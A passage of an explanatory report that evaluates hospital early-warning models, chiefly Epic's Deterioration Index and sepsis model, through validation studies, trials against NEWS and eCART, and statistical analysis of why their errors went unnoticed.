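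Sensitivity among patients under 60 was also only 56% of the level among older patients, although a high score in a younger patient was more likely to be right. This is to be expected from a formula that adds points for age, because a younger patient has to be sicker to reach the same total. Sensitivity was about a third lower among American Indian and Alaska Native patients than among White patients, but only 33 patients in the first group deteriorated, too few for a firm conclusion.

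### The index in the first months of COVID-19

In April 2020, Epic promoted the index for use with COVID-19 patients, though it had built the index before the disease existed. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) quoted a doctor as saying the index was "helping save lives" but gave no accuracy figures. Epic said that Stanford and other organizations were validating the index for COVID-19 and that many hospitals had already finished their own checks. According to a summary by KFF Health News, the news site STAT reported two days later that dozens of hospitals were using the index on these patients while many were still struggling to validate it.

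Epic (2020) announced that by mid-May, 21 organizations were using its deterioration index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients. The company cited a favorable study from six health systems and a result from Parkview Health, where the index had shown a high risk more than three hours ahead in over 40% of the cases in which a patient needed a ventilator. It had not given that much warning in the remaining cases, which could have been more than half.

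In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Singh, Valley and colleagues published what they called the first public independent validation of the index in any group of patients. They studied 392 hospital stays by 369 people with COVID-19 at Michigan Medicine between March 9 and May 20, 2020. The hospital had been running the index in silent mode since late 2018. In 103 stays (26%), the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.79.

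The researchers worked with the intensive care doctors on their team to choose a high-risk threshold of 68.8. About 54 stays reached it, and the patient deteriorated in 40 of them, a PPV of 74%. Half of the warnings came at least 24 hours ahead. A hospital could reasonably have used a score that high to decide whom to watch more closely.

A score below the threshold was much less informative. Of the 103 patients who deteriorated, 63 never reached 68.8, and they made up 19% of all patients who stayed below it. The PPV of 74% would also be lower on an ordinary ward. If 5% of patients deteriorated instead of 26%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 30%.

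Hospitals also hoped the score would identify patients who could safely move to a field hospital or go home. Singh and colleagues studied the 286 patients who were still in the hospital after 48 hours and had not deteriorated. The highest score each patient had reached by then predicted later deterioration with an AUROC of only 0.65. Among patients whose scores had never exceeded 37.9, 10% went on to deteriorate, compared with 19% of the whole group. The low-scoring patients had about half the risk, but 10% is still high for patients about to leave the hospital. The researchers advised against reducing anyone's care on the basis of the score alone. The size of the low-risk group is also uncertain. The paper reports 14 patients, or 13%, but 14 is not 13% of 286, and the paper's other figures imply about 50 patients.

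The index ranked Michigan's COVID-19 patients about as well as it ranks other patients. The hospitals that adopted it early were fairly lucky, because they could not have known this from published evidence. A later study of 500 COVID-19 patients, which Patel and colleagues include, found an AUROC of 0.63.

### A comparison with NEWS and eCART

It is hard to judge a model's value from its AUROC without knowing how well a simpler tool would do. The obvious comparison for deterioration models is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians in London introduced in 2012. It gives points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, for a total between 0 and 20. Anyone may use it, and a nurse can work it out on paper. Ambulance services and acute hospitals in England must use its successor, NEWS2, according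 to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 review.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between 2019 and 2023. In 16,693 stays (4.6%), a ward patient moved to intensive care or died. The six included eCART, a gradient-boosted tree model with dozens more inputs than NEWS.

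The researchers matched the thresholds to make the comparison fair. At the moderate-risk setting, each scoring system caught about half of the cases when every individual score was counted separately. At the high-risk setting, each had the same specificity as a NEWS of 7. PPV in the table is the share of high scores followed by deterioration within 24 hours.

| | eCART | NEWS | Deterioration Index |
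|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Moderate-risk threshold | 94 | 5 | 41 |
| PPV | 17.3% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| Stays flagged | 73,761 | 115,301 | 121,471 |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 13,989 | 14,055 | 13,685 |
| High-risk threshold | 97 | 7 | 54 |
| PPV | 23.3% | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Stays flagged | 46,682 | 51,491 | 37,996 |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 12,711 | 11,238 | 8,967 |

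Epic's index had the lowest PPV of all six scores at both settings. An Epic score of 41 or more still meant nearly six times the average risk, because only about 1% of all scores preceded deterioration. NEWS, which uses six bedside observations, did better.

In practice, however, the gap between NEWS and the index is small. At the moderate setting, the index flagged 6,170 more stays than NEWS and caught 370 fewer deteriorating patients. The extra stays amount to fewer than four a day across all seven hospitals combined, over more than four years. At the high setting, the index had a lower PPV per score, but 24% of the patients it flagged deteriorated at some point, against 22% for NEWS. It also flagged fewer patients and missed more cases, which some hospitals might accept.

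Edelson and colleagues also report that the median lead time at the high threshold was one hour for the index, eight for NEWS and eleven for eCART. They counted every missed case as a lead time of zero, and the index missed 46% of cases at this threshold. Its median is low mainly because of those misses, so the patients it did flag typically had much more than an hour's warning.

eCART's advantage is much larger. At the moderate setting, it caught slightly more deteriorating patients than Epic's index while flagging 47,710 fewer stays, or about 28 fewer a day. One likely reason is that eCART uses trends, such as the highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours. Epic's index uses only the latest value of each input, and Singh and colleagues saw it swing widely from one 15-minute score to the next as new values replaced old ones. Complex software can therefore improve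 on a paper score, although Epic's did not at Yale.

Some of the researchers had helped develop eCART, and the paper's affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained Food and Drug Administration clearance for it. Their interest in the result is a reason to want an independent test of eCART's lead. It matters less for the comparison between Epic's index and NEWS, because neither tool was theirs.

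Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the index appeared to beat NEWS in studies at two other hospitals, Michigan and Vanderbilt. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short* adds that the Vanderbilt result held for predictions three and six hours ahead. Vanderbilt counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration. If staff there could see the index when they decided whether to call, their calls would tend to agree with it, which would make it look more accurate. Even with that possible bias, the published comparisons show that the two tools have similar accuracy and that their order changes from one hospital to the next, so they do not establish that NEWS is reliably better.

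### Meeting the advertised accuracy without adding much

At most sites, version 1 of the sepsis model was less accurate than its developer reported, as was the no-show model in both its studies. The Deterioration Index comes close to a different problem, in which a model is as accurate as reported but gives staff little more than a simpler score would.

A hospital is likely to discover only the first problem. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently on their own patients before using it. A hospital that did this with the Deterioration Index might well find an AUROC of about 0.80, see that this matched Epic's documentation and switch the index on. It would also have to calculate NEWS for the same patients to learn that NEWS does roughly as well. The calculation takes little extra work because the record already holds most of the inputs.

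Epic offered Yale the index at no extra cost, the Yale Daily News reports, and NEWS is also free. The index updates automatically, and a hospital can program its record system to calculate NEWS automatically too. With NEWS, staff can see which observation raised the score and by how much, but Epic has not published the weights in its formula.

Matching NEWS would still be worthwhile if the index found different patients, especially those staff had overlooked, but nobody has shown that it does. Byrd and colleagues read the records of 50 Minnesota patients who had deteriorated and found no case they considered preventable, mostly because staff already knew the patient was critically ill or had moved the patient to intensive care for closer monitoring. That is a small sample, but Edelson and colleagues, with more than 360,000 stays, could not say whether any of the six scores they studied, including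 eCART, had identified a patient clinicians were not already worried about.

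## Accurate predictions and better outcomes are separate questions

An alert helps a patient only if staff see it, believe it and act sooner than they otherwise would, and only if acting sooner improves the patient's outcome. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee any of these steps. Even a mediocre model can do some good if it flags untreated patients and staff respond.

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 septic patients a year has to choose between two models. Model A flags 800 of them in time, but doctors are already treating 720 of those, and staff dismiss half of its pop-up alerts. Model B flags only 400, but doctors have not yet treated 160 of those, and a pharmacist phones about each one.

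| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged in time | 800 | 400 |
| Not already under treatment | 80 | 160 |
| Staff see and believe the alert | 40 | 144 |
| Treated earlier as a result | 30 | 108 |
| Deaths averted, if earlier treatment saves 1 in 25 | about 1 | about 4 |

The numbers are invented, but each of these steps also excludes some patients in real hospitals. An emergency doctor at UC San Diego Health may have 15 to 20 patients at once and never open the chart that would display an alert, so the hospital sent its alerts to nurses, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). At Ochsner, staff recorded that most patients nurses had confirmed as possible sepsis cases were already receiving appropriate care. At Oregon, version 2's median lead over the clinician was 3.4 hours, but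 Wong and colleagues found practically no lead for a quarter of the septic patients the model flagged.

### Whether earlier treatment helps

The benefit of giving antibiotics sooner is uncertain. *The Association Between Antibiotic Delay Intervals and Hospital Mortality* (Tran, 2021) describes a meta-analysis of 13 studies with about 33,000 patients, in which mortality was no different between patients who received antibiotics within an hour and those who received them after one to three hours. NEJM Journal Watch adds that the studies were of low quality overall and measured the delay from different points, some from triage and others from later.

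A more recent study suggests that delay matters more for some patients than for others. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026) reports that Rhee and colleagues studied patients treated for suspected infection at nine hospitals. They found that NEWS2 could identify those in whom later antibiotics were associated with more deaths. If these are mainly the visibly sick, staff are also most likely to notice them without software, so an alert would add the least for these patients.

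### A randomized trial of version 1

The strongest evidence for a sepsis alert concerns version 1 of Epic's model, which performed poorly at Michigan. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues tested it in MetroHealth's main emergency department in Cleveland between August and December 2019 (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*). Tarabichi's 2021 slides for the Ohio Hospital Association, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, describe the software as Epic's penalized logistic regression, which is version 1.

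MetroHealth first ran the model in silent mode for nine months. At a threshold of 5, it had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 68.4%. These figures are not comparable with Michigan's 33% and 83%, because MetroHealth measured how well the score predicted death or at least three days in intensive care among patients with a suspected infection. The alert came before antibiotics 53.6% of the time, so it could potentially speed up treatment in those cases.

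In the trial, the last digit of each patient's internal identification number determined whether staff would see an alert. In one group, an alert put a flag on the department's tracking board and notified a pharmacist, while in the other, the software recorded the alert without showing it to staff. The researchers compared the two groups using the 598 patients who had an alert. One measure was how many of 28 days each patient was alive and out of hospital.

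| | Alert hidden (313 patients) | Alert shown (285 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Median length of stay | 4.0 days | 3.2 days | 0.12 |
| Died in hospital | 25 (8.0%) | 13 (4.6%) | 0.086 |
| Died within 28 days | 31 (9.9%) | 17 (6.0%) | 0.077 |
| Returned within 28 days | 96 (30.7%) | 70 (24.6%) | 0.096 |

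Outcomes were better with the alert in every row, but only the first two differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. For deaths in hospital, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 7 percentage points fewer with the alert to just under half a point more.

The alert probably sped up treatment. In the 341 patients whose score reached the threshold before they received antibiotics, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.6 hours to 2.7, a larger drop than in the whole group. This difference would be expected if the alert caused the change, because an alert can't speed up treatment that has already been given.

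Treating patients 42 minutes sooner is a less plausible explanation for the other differences. Even if each hour of delay raises mortality by 9%, the high end of the observational estimates, treating patients that much sooner would lower a death rate of 8.0% only to about 7.5%. Tarabichi also reports a correlation of −0.18 between time to antibiotics and days alive and out of hospital, so time to antibiotics accounts for about 3% of the variation in those days. Either the alert improved care in another way, such as by drawing more attention to the patient, or chance exaggerated its effect.

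The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from Epic's formula. The time from alert to antibiotic order fell from 1.4 hours to 0.6, and the time from order to first dose fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4. A prediction doesn't speed up the delivery of a drug that has already been ordered, so the pharmacist probably caused the second reduction. A third group, in which a simpler rule notified the pharmacist, would have shown whether the hospital needed a prediction model.

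In a statement from MetroHealth, Tarabichi argued that other recent studies had tested the score in isolation, which did not reflect how hospitals would use it. He is right that a test of accuracy leaves out the people who respond to the alerts. But the two kinds of study are compatible. Version 1 could miss most septic patients at Michigan and still help some of the patients it flagged in Cleveland get antibiotics sooner. The Cleveland hospital had limited it to the emergency department, tested it beforehand and assigned a pharmacist to respond.

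A larger but weaker study found less evidence of benefit. Physician's Weekly describes a comparison of nine hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis tool in November 2018, along with staff education and standard order sets, and six that did not. The study covered 6,926 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock, and compared changes over time in the two groups to remove any trend that affected both. The groups differed by 6.7 percentage points in how often patients received Medicare's full set of sepsis treatments, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.105).

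### An accurate model that saved four minutes

A cluster-randomized trial, which assigns groups of patients instead of individuals, tested a much more accurate model at a Thai hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.93, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Among 574 septic patients, 68.4% of those with the alert received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of those without it. The median time from triage to antibiotics fell from 50 minutes to 46.

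The gain was four minutes in the trial of the better model and 42 minutes in the trial of version 1. The likely reason is that the Thai hospital already gave antibiotics quickly. Nearly nine in ten of its patients without the alert had antibiotics within three hours, whereas at MetroHealth about half of those who received antibiotics waited longer than that. How much an alert can improve care depends heavily on how care worked before the alert was introduced. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) reported no gain in speed from a new screening score at a different Thai emergency department.

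Randomized evidence of this kind is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, another review, found that only three of its 11 studies had examined how an alert affected care or outcomes, not just its diagnostic accuracy. One was the Thai trial. The other two, of systems called TREWS and COMPOSER, were not randomized, and both reported fewer deaths.

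### TREWS and the patients whose doctors responded

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper, Adams and colleagues analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. Boussina and colleagues report that mortality, organ failure and length of stay were all significantly lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert.

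Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study tests whether patients do better when clinicians respond to the alert. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know whether patients do better when it is installed, and the two effects can differ widely. A doctor who confirms an alert quickly may have already been at the bedside and might have recognised the sepsis without it. Patients whose alerts go unconfirmed may have an unusual illness that is hard to diagnose, or may have arrived on a night when the department was overwhelmed. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences that appear in the record, such as age and blood pressure, but not for how busy the doctor was.

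The same weakness is easier to see in a 2026 trial of a cardiac arrest model. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* divided 2,906 ward patients with an alert by whether staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours. Cardiac arrest followed in 1.06% of those who were reassessed or treated (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the rest (about 31). But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert had little chance of being reassessed first. Unless the analysis corrected for this, such patients would tend to fall into the comparison group and make the response look more effective than it was.

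### COMPOSER and the deaths that did not occur

Boussina and colleagues built COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, and switched on its alerts in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. If a patient's data differ too much from its training records, COMPOSER classifies the case as indeterminate and raises no alert. They compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

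The paper's main result is that COMPOSER was associated with a 1.9-point fall in hospital mortality among septic patients, or 22 lives in five months. The observed death rate fell by less than half as much, from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference well within the range of chance. The rest of the effect comes from a statistical model's estimate, based on earlier trends and patient characteristics, that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. Such a rise is possible because the alerts ran mostly in winter. But the patients in the two periods had the same median lactate and the same median scores for organ failure and chronic illness, so these measures don't show that the later patients were sicker.

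Before-and-after studies of sepsis can also mislead because an alert can change who counts as septic. Sepsis-3 counts only patients who had cultures taken and were given antibiotics. If an alert prompts doctors to test and treat more people with mild infections, the death rate among "septic" patients will fall even if every patient fares the same as before. In San Diego, the number of septic patients rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths among them stayed at about three every four days. A busy winter may explain the extra cases, and the unchanged organ failure scores suggest they were not milder, but the study cannot rule out that the alert added mild cases.

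The changes in treatment also look too small to account for 22 lives, even though the alert could have helped in more than one way. The share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 82.8% to 84.6%, which would be about 21 more people if the measure applied to all 1,152. More patients also received enough fluid, and some may have had antibiotics earlier within the permitted time.

The researchers point out that patients received antibiotics sooner when a nurse answered the alert by promising to notify a doctor at once. They estimate that an 80-year-old man with typical scores would wait 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics in that case, against 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But patients whose treatment was already under way received antibiotics almost as quickly as those whose nurses promised to call, so the nurse's answer may mostly reflect how sick the patient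 looked.

Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves mainly poorer patients. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw definite conclusions about cause from their study design, and that a new alert may help at first just by making staff more aware of sepsis. They know of no other improvement program during the period.

### The Deterioration Index at Stanford

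Hospitals that can't randomize have a better option than comparing one year with the next. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used it in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* to study Epic's Deterioration Index on four general wards at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the doctor, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes.

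A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is hardly different from one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only the second triggers the alert. The researchers fitted one line to the outcomes of patients just below 65 and another to those of patients just above. If the alert has no effect, the lines should meet at the threshold, so a gap between them estimates its effect. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, avoids most of the problems of a before-and-after study, but it estimates the effect only for patients with scores close to 65.

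The study covered 9,938 patients in 2021 and 2022, of whom 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold. The alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the share who had a cardiac arrest, moved to intensive care or needed the rapid response team (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). When Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis on patients whose alerts nobody saw, they found no significant difference, which supports their method. However, the result is fragile, because the confidence interval included zero once they added patients more than nine points from the threshold.

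Deaths fell by an estimated 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise, so the study is consistent with a large benefit, no effect or a large harm.

Staff decide when to make emergency calls, so fewer calls do not necessarily mean healthier patients. If the checklist has already brought a doctor to the bedside, the nurse may see no need to call the rapid response team, even if the patient is just as ill. That could avoid an unnecessary call or delay a necessary one. The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to show which happened.

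The index was not especially accurate at Stanford, where the hospital's own earlier test found a sensitivity and positive predictive value of only about 20% each at a threshold of 65. If the benefit is real, it came from combining a weak predictor with a well-organised response. Gallo and colleagues say that they tested the two together, not the score alone. NEWS, which is about as accurate, might have done as well with the same checklist.

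Other evidence on deterioration alerts is mixed. Gallo and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only one trial that randomized individual patients, and that trial showed no significant effect on transfers to intensive care. Three hospitals in South Korea introduced DeepCARS, a model that uses four vital signs, on different dates. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports 21% fewer cardiac arrests on the wards and 15% fewer deaths in hospital, among 164,761 admissions. The different starting dates make it less likely that a single outside event explains the result, but having only three hospitals limits this protection.

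### What the alerts cost

Critics of sepsis alerts usually object that they take up staff time, cause alert fatigue and lead to unnecessary treatment. PPV sets an upper limit on some of these problems, but it doesn't measure any of them.

None of the impact studies described here measured how long nurses spend on each flagged patient, so any figure for nursing hours is based on an assumed time per patient. The net change in workload also depends on what the hospital used before. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that UCHealth in Colorado had 19% fewer alerts with Epic's model than with an older warning score (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*).

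Staff with alert fatigue should ignore more alerts over time. In San Diego, where each nurse received fewer than two a month, staff closed only 5.9% without giving a reason, and their responses stayed much the same for five months. That result is weak evidence about hospitals with many more alerts. The complaints that led Michigan to pause its alerts in 2020 are good evidence that the alerts were a burden, but they don't show whether anyone missed a sick patient as a result.

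Unnecessary antibiotics are the easiest harm to overestimate from PPV. A PPV of 12% does not mean that 88% of flagged patients received drugs they didn't need, because doctors do not treat everyone the software flags. At MetroHealth, about 70% of flagged patients received antibiotics, both in the group whose alerts staff saw and in the group whose alerts were hidden. The two groups also received similar amounts of intravenous fluid and had similar numbers of diagnoses of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. Epic (2021) cited the study as showing better outcomes with no increase in harmful treatment. But with 598 patients, the trial could not have excluded a rise of five percentage points in antibiotic use, and *C. difficile* is too rare for a trial of that size to measure a change in it reliably.

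There is still reason to check whether sepsis alerts lead to unnecessary treatment. According to Tarabichi's slides, pressure on hospitals to meet a time target for antibiotics in pneumonia led to misdiagnosis and overuse. NEJM Journal Watch similarly reports that current sepsis targets have led emergency departments to give antibiotics to people without an infection. Boussina and colleagues did not measure how their alert affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, who are the most likely to suffer from unnecessary treatment.

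### Whether the sepsis model harmed patients

Wong and colleagues write that hospitals often install sepsis tools without testing them locally, "potentially compromising sepsis care through missed or delayed treatment". Version 1 missed two-thirds of the septic patients at Michigan, but that does not necessarily mean their doctors missed them too, since doctors were diagnosing sepsis before hospitals had the model.

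Version 1 could have killed someone only by making care worse than it would otherwise have been. This could happen if staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was safe, if false alarms kept a nurse from a sicker patient, if a hospital switched off a better alert to make room for Epic's, or if a patient without sepsis had a severe reaction to an antibiotic that the alert had prompted. All of these are plausible, but a validation study can't detect them because it has no comparison group. Suppose 300 septic patients die in a hospital that uses the model. If 290 would have died without it, the model caused ten deaths; if 310 would have died, it prevented ten. Its sensitivity, PPV and AUROC could be identical in both cases.

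The same argument applies to claims of benefit. When Epic said that its model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might have missed, it was also guessing what would have happened under conditions nobody observed.

The MetroHealth trial is the only randomized evidence in this report on whether version 1 affects deaths, and it leans towards benefit. It makes a large increase in deaths among flagged patients unlikely, at least in an emergency department with a pharmacist on call for the alerts. But the trial left out patients who never triggered an alert, who are the ones false reassurance would harm. MetroHealth staff also had less reason than staff elsewhere to be reassured when they saw no alert, because the system was hiding half of the alerts.

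A trial that could show whether sepsis alerts change mortality would have to be very large and count every septic patient, flagged or not. If about 10% of septic patients die in hospital, detecting a change of one percentage point in either direction takes roughly 13,500 septic patients in each group. Wong and colleagues had 7,401 in total across four health systems.

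## Why the errors stayed invisible: delay, labels and treatment

Checking a model's accuracy takes far fewer patients than finding out whether it saves lives. At Michigan, about two weeks of admissions would have been enough to show that version 1 of the sepsis model ranked patients less well than Epic reported. The result came out two and a half years after the first of those admissions.

### Three delays

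Researchers can tell whether a prediction was right only after the patient's outcome has occurred and entered the record in a form they can use as a label. Somebody then has to compare the labels with the predictions.

Sepsis usually occurs soon after arrival. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the typical septic patient met the criteria between 3.7 and 8.7 hours after reaching the hospital, depending on the health system. For outcomes that take much longer, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking an earlier substitute. A hospital with a model of 30-day survival could measure how well the model predicts five-day survival and treat a drop in performance as an early sign that the model may be failing.

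A case of sepsis can be labelled only some time after it begins. The CDC's rule for sepsis requires four days of antibiotics, and Michigan's definition also used diagnosis codes, which are generally complete only after the patient has left the hospital. Septic patients in the second Michigan study stayed for a median of 11 days. A month is therefore a reasonable allowance for labelling most cases.

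Comparing the model's scores with the labeled cases took by far the longest. The first Michigan study began with patients admitted on December 6, 2018. At about eight sepsis cases a day, the hospital had 100 by December 18. Allowing a month for labels, somebody could have compared those cases with the model's scores in mid-January 2019. The study appeared on June 21, 2021, 928 days after the first admission. Waiting for the cases and their labels explains about 43 of those days, or 5%.

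The researchers were working for part of the other 885 days. They collected data until October 2019, and the next 20 months included analysis, writing and peer review, mostly during the pandemic. But hundreds of other hospitals had the same software and patients to test it on, and very few of them published a test. One exception was University of Colorado Health, whose preprint compared the model with an older warning score.

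The analysis itself doesn't have to be slow. Wong and colleagues analyzed 227,091 visits at four health systems between July 23 and August 19, 2025. Those four weeks probably don't include the time spent agreeing on a definition of sepsis and getting ethical approval, but a hospital has to do most of that work only once.

Medical prediction models commonly go a long time without an update. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the example of EuroSCORE, a risk model for heart surgery. It quickly became outdated because patients' outcomes improved, but its successor came some 13 years after the original. Jenkins and colleagues also object to calling a model "validated", because the word suggests that nobody needs to test it again.

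### Why 100 cases would have been enough

An AUROC calculated from a sample of patients is an estimate. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)}

A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of patients with sepsis and n₀ is the number without. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen patients with sepsis both score higher than one randomly chosen patient without it. Q₂ is the probability that one randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than two randomly chosen patients without it. If the scores follow a simple theoretical distribution, Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

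At Michigan's sepsis rate of 6.6%, 100 septic patients come with about 1,407 others. An AUROC of 0.63 gives:

- A² = 0.397, Q₁ = 0.460 and Q₂ = 0.487
- the three terms in the square brackets: 0.2 + 6.2 + 126.7 = 133.1
- SE = √(133.1 ÷ 140,700) = 0.031

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 0.06, so it runs from 0.57 to 0.69. The lowest figure Epic had reported, 0.76, is well above it. The table shows the same calculation for other periods.

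| Days of admissions | Septic patients | 95% interval around 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 0.51 to 0.75 |
| 13 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 400 | 0.60 to 0.66 |
| 319 | 2,552 | 0.62 to 0.64 |

The last row matches the interval that the Michigan researchers published. This is a useful check on the formula, because Hanley and McNeil were mainly interested in AUROCs of 0.80 or more. A sample of 100 cases could still have given too high a result by chance, but by the same formula, if the true figure was 0.63, about 99 in 100 such samples would have given an interval that excluded 0.76.

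The calculation assumes that the labels are correct, the two weeks are typical of the year and the stays are independent. The last assumption isn't quite true, because the 38,455 stays at Michigan came from 27,697 people, so the real interval would be slightly wider.

It also assumes one score per stay. Treating every 15-minute score as a separate patient would make the interval far too narrow, and the result might not be comparable with the vendor's. The hospital's definition of sepsis may also differ from the vendor's. If so, a low AUROC doesn't prove the vendor's figure wrong, but it still measures how well the model finds the patients the hospital cares about.

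Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of septic patients, so adding thousands of patients without sepsis hardly narrows the interval. This is an obstacle for small hospitals. Each of the two smallest in Mass General Brigham's network would need nearly a year to collect 100 sepsis cases. The four large systems in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study all recorded 100 cases within about 23 days on average, and Emory needed only four days.

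### What one nurse can learn from the alerts

Thousands of nurses and doctors received the alerts every day but did not discover how often the model was wrong. Suppose a nurse looks after 200 patients a year on a ward where the model performs as it did at Michigan. The model flags 36 of them, of whom 4 have sepsis. Another 9 develop sepsis without an alert.

The nurse will notice many of the 32 false alarms, because each one interrupts other work. The 9 missed cases trigger no alert. When one of these patients becomes visibly ill, the nurse calls a doctor and treatment begins. Neither has a reason to look up that morning's sepsis score, and the patient's record will describe the infection without mentioning the software error.

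False alarms are weak evidence about a model's quality, because even a good model's alerts are mostly false when sepsis is uncommon. A nurse who finds that most alerts are false can't tell whether the model is poor, the threshold is low or sepsis is rare.

Even with perfect notes, a nurse could not tell whether the model performed as well as Epic reported or no better than chance. With 13 septic patients in a year, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.63 runs from about 0.46 to 0.80, which includes both 0.5 (chance) and Epic's 0.76. To calculate the AUROC, the nurse would also need the scores of patients who never had an alert.

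Staff can notice a sudden change in the number of alerts, as Michigan's nurses did in April 2020. Consistently low accuracy is much harder to detect. Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that a health system that does notice them has no obvious way to share the information. An injury clearly linked to the software may lead to a report to the Food and Drug Administration. A missed sepsis case rarely has such a clear link, because the infection is the direct cause of the harm.

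### When treatment hides a correct prediction

Once a hospital switches its alerts on, an alert may lead a doctor to treat a patient in time to prevent the predicted event. The record will then show a false alarm, and a larger sample doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care. It flags 150 patients, including 75 of those 100. In silent mode, nobody responds to the flags. With the alerts on, staff treat all 150 flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 75 expected cases of deterioration.

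| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 75 | 45 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 75 | 105 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 25 | 25 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 825 | 825 |
| PPV | 50% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 64% |

The model is the same in both columns. Thirty patients are better off because of it, but its measured accuracy has fallen. A hospital that assumed the model had got worse might switch off a useful alert. It might also retrain the model on the new records, and the model would then learn that patients like those 30 are at low risk.

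MetroHealth's randomized trial of version 1 may contain a real example. Among flagged patients, 8.0% died in hospital when the software hid the alert and 4.6% when staff saw it. The alert's PPV for death was therefore more than 40% lower in the second group, even though the software and threshold were the same. The difference in deaths could be due to chance, but if it was real, the PPV was lower because showing staff the alert prevented deaths.

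Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, show how large the effect can become in principle. They took a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86 and simulated treatment for the untreated patients it had flagged. Each of these patients had a set probability of being treated, and treatment had a set probability of preventing a bad outcome. As both probabilities approached 100%, the AUROC fell to 0.24, although the model's predictions had not changed. It fell below 0.5 because almost all the remaining bad outcomes were among patients with low scores. The team first presented these results in 2025 in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (NEJM AI).

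The figure of 0.24 is for an extreme case in which staff treat nearly every flagged patient and the treatment nearly always works. No sepsis treatment works nearly that often.

The opposite error can occur when an alert prompts the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) discusses predictions that come true because people believe them. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients for whom a model predicts a poor outcome, those patients may do badly for that reason, and the model will appear accurate while it causes harm.

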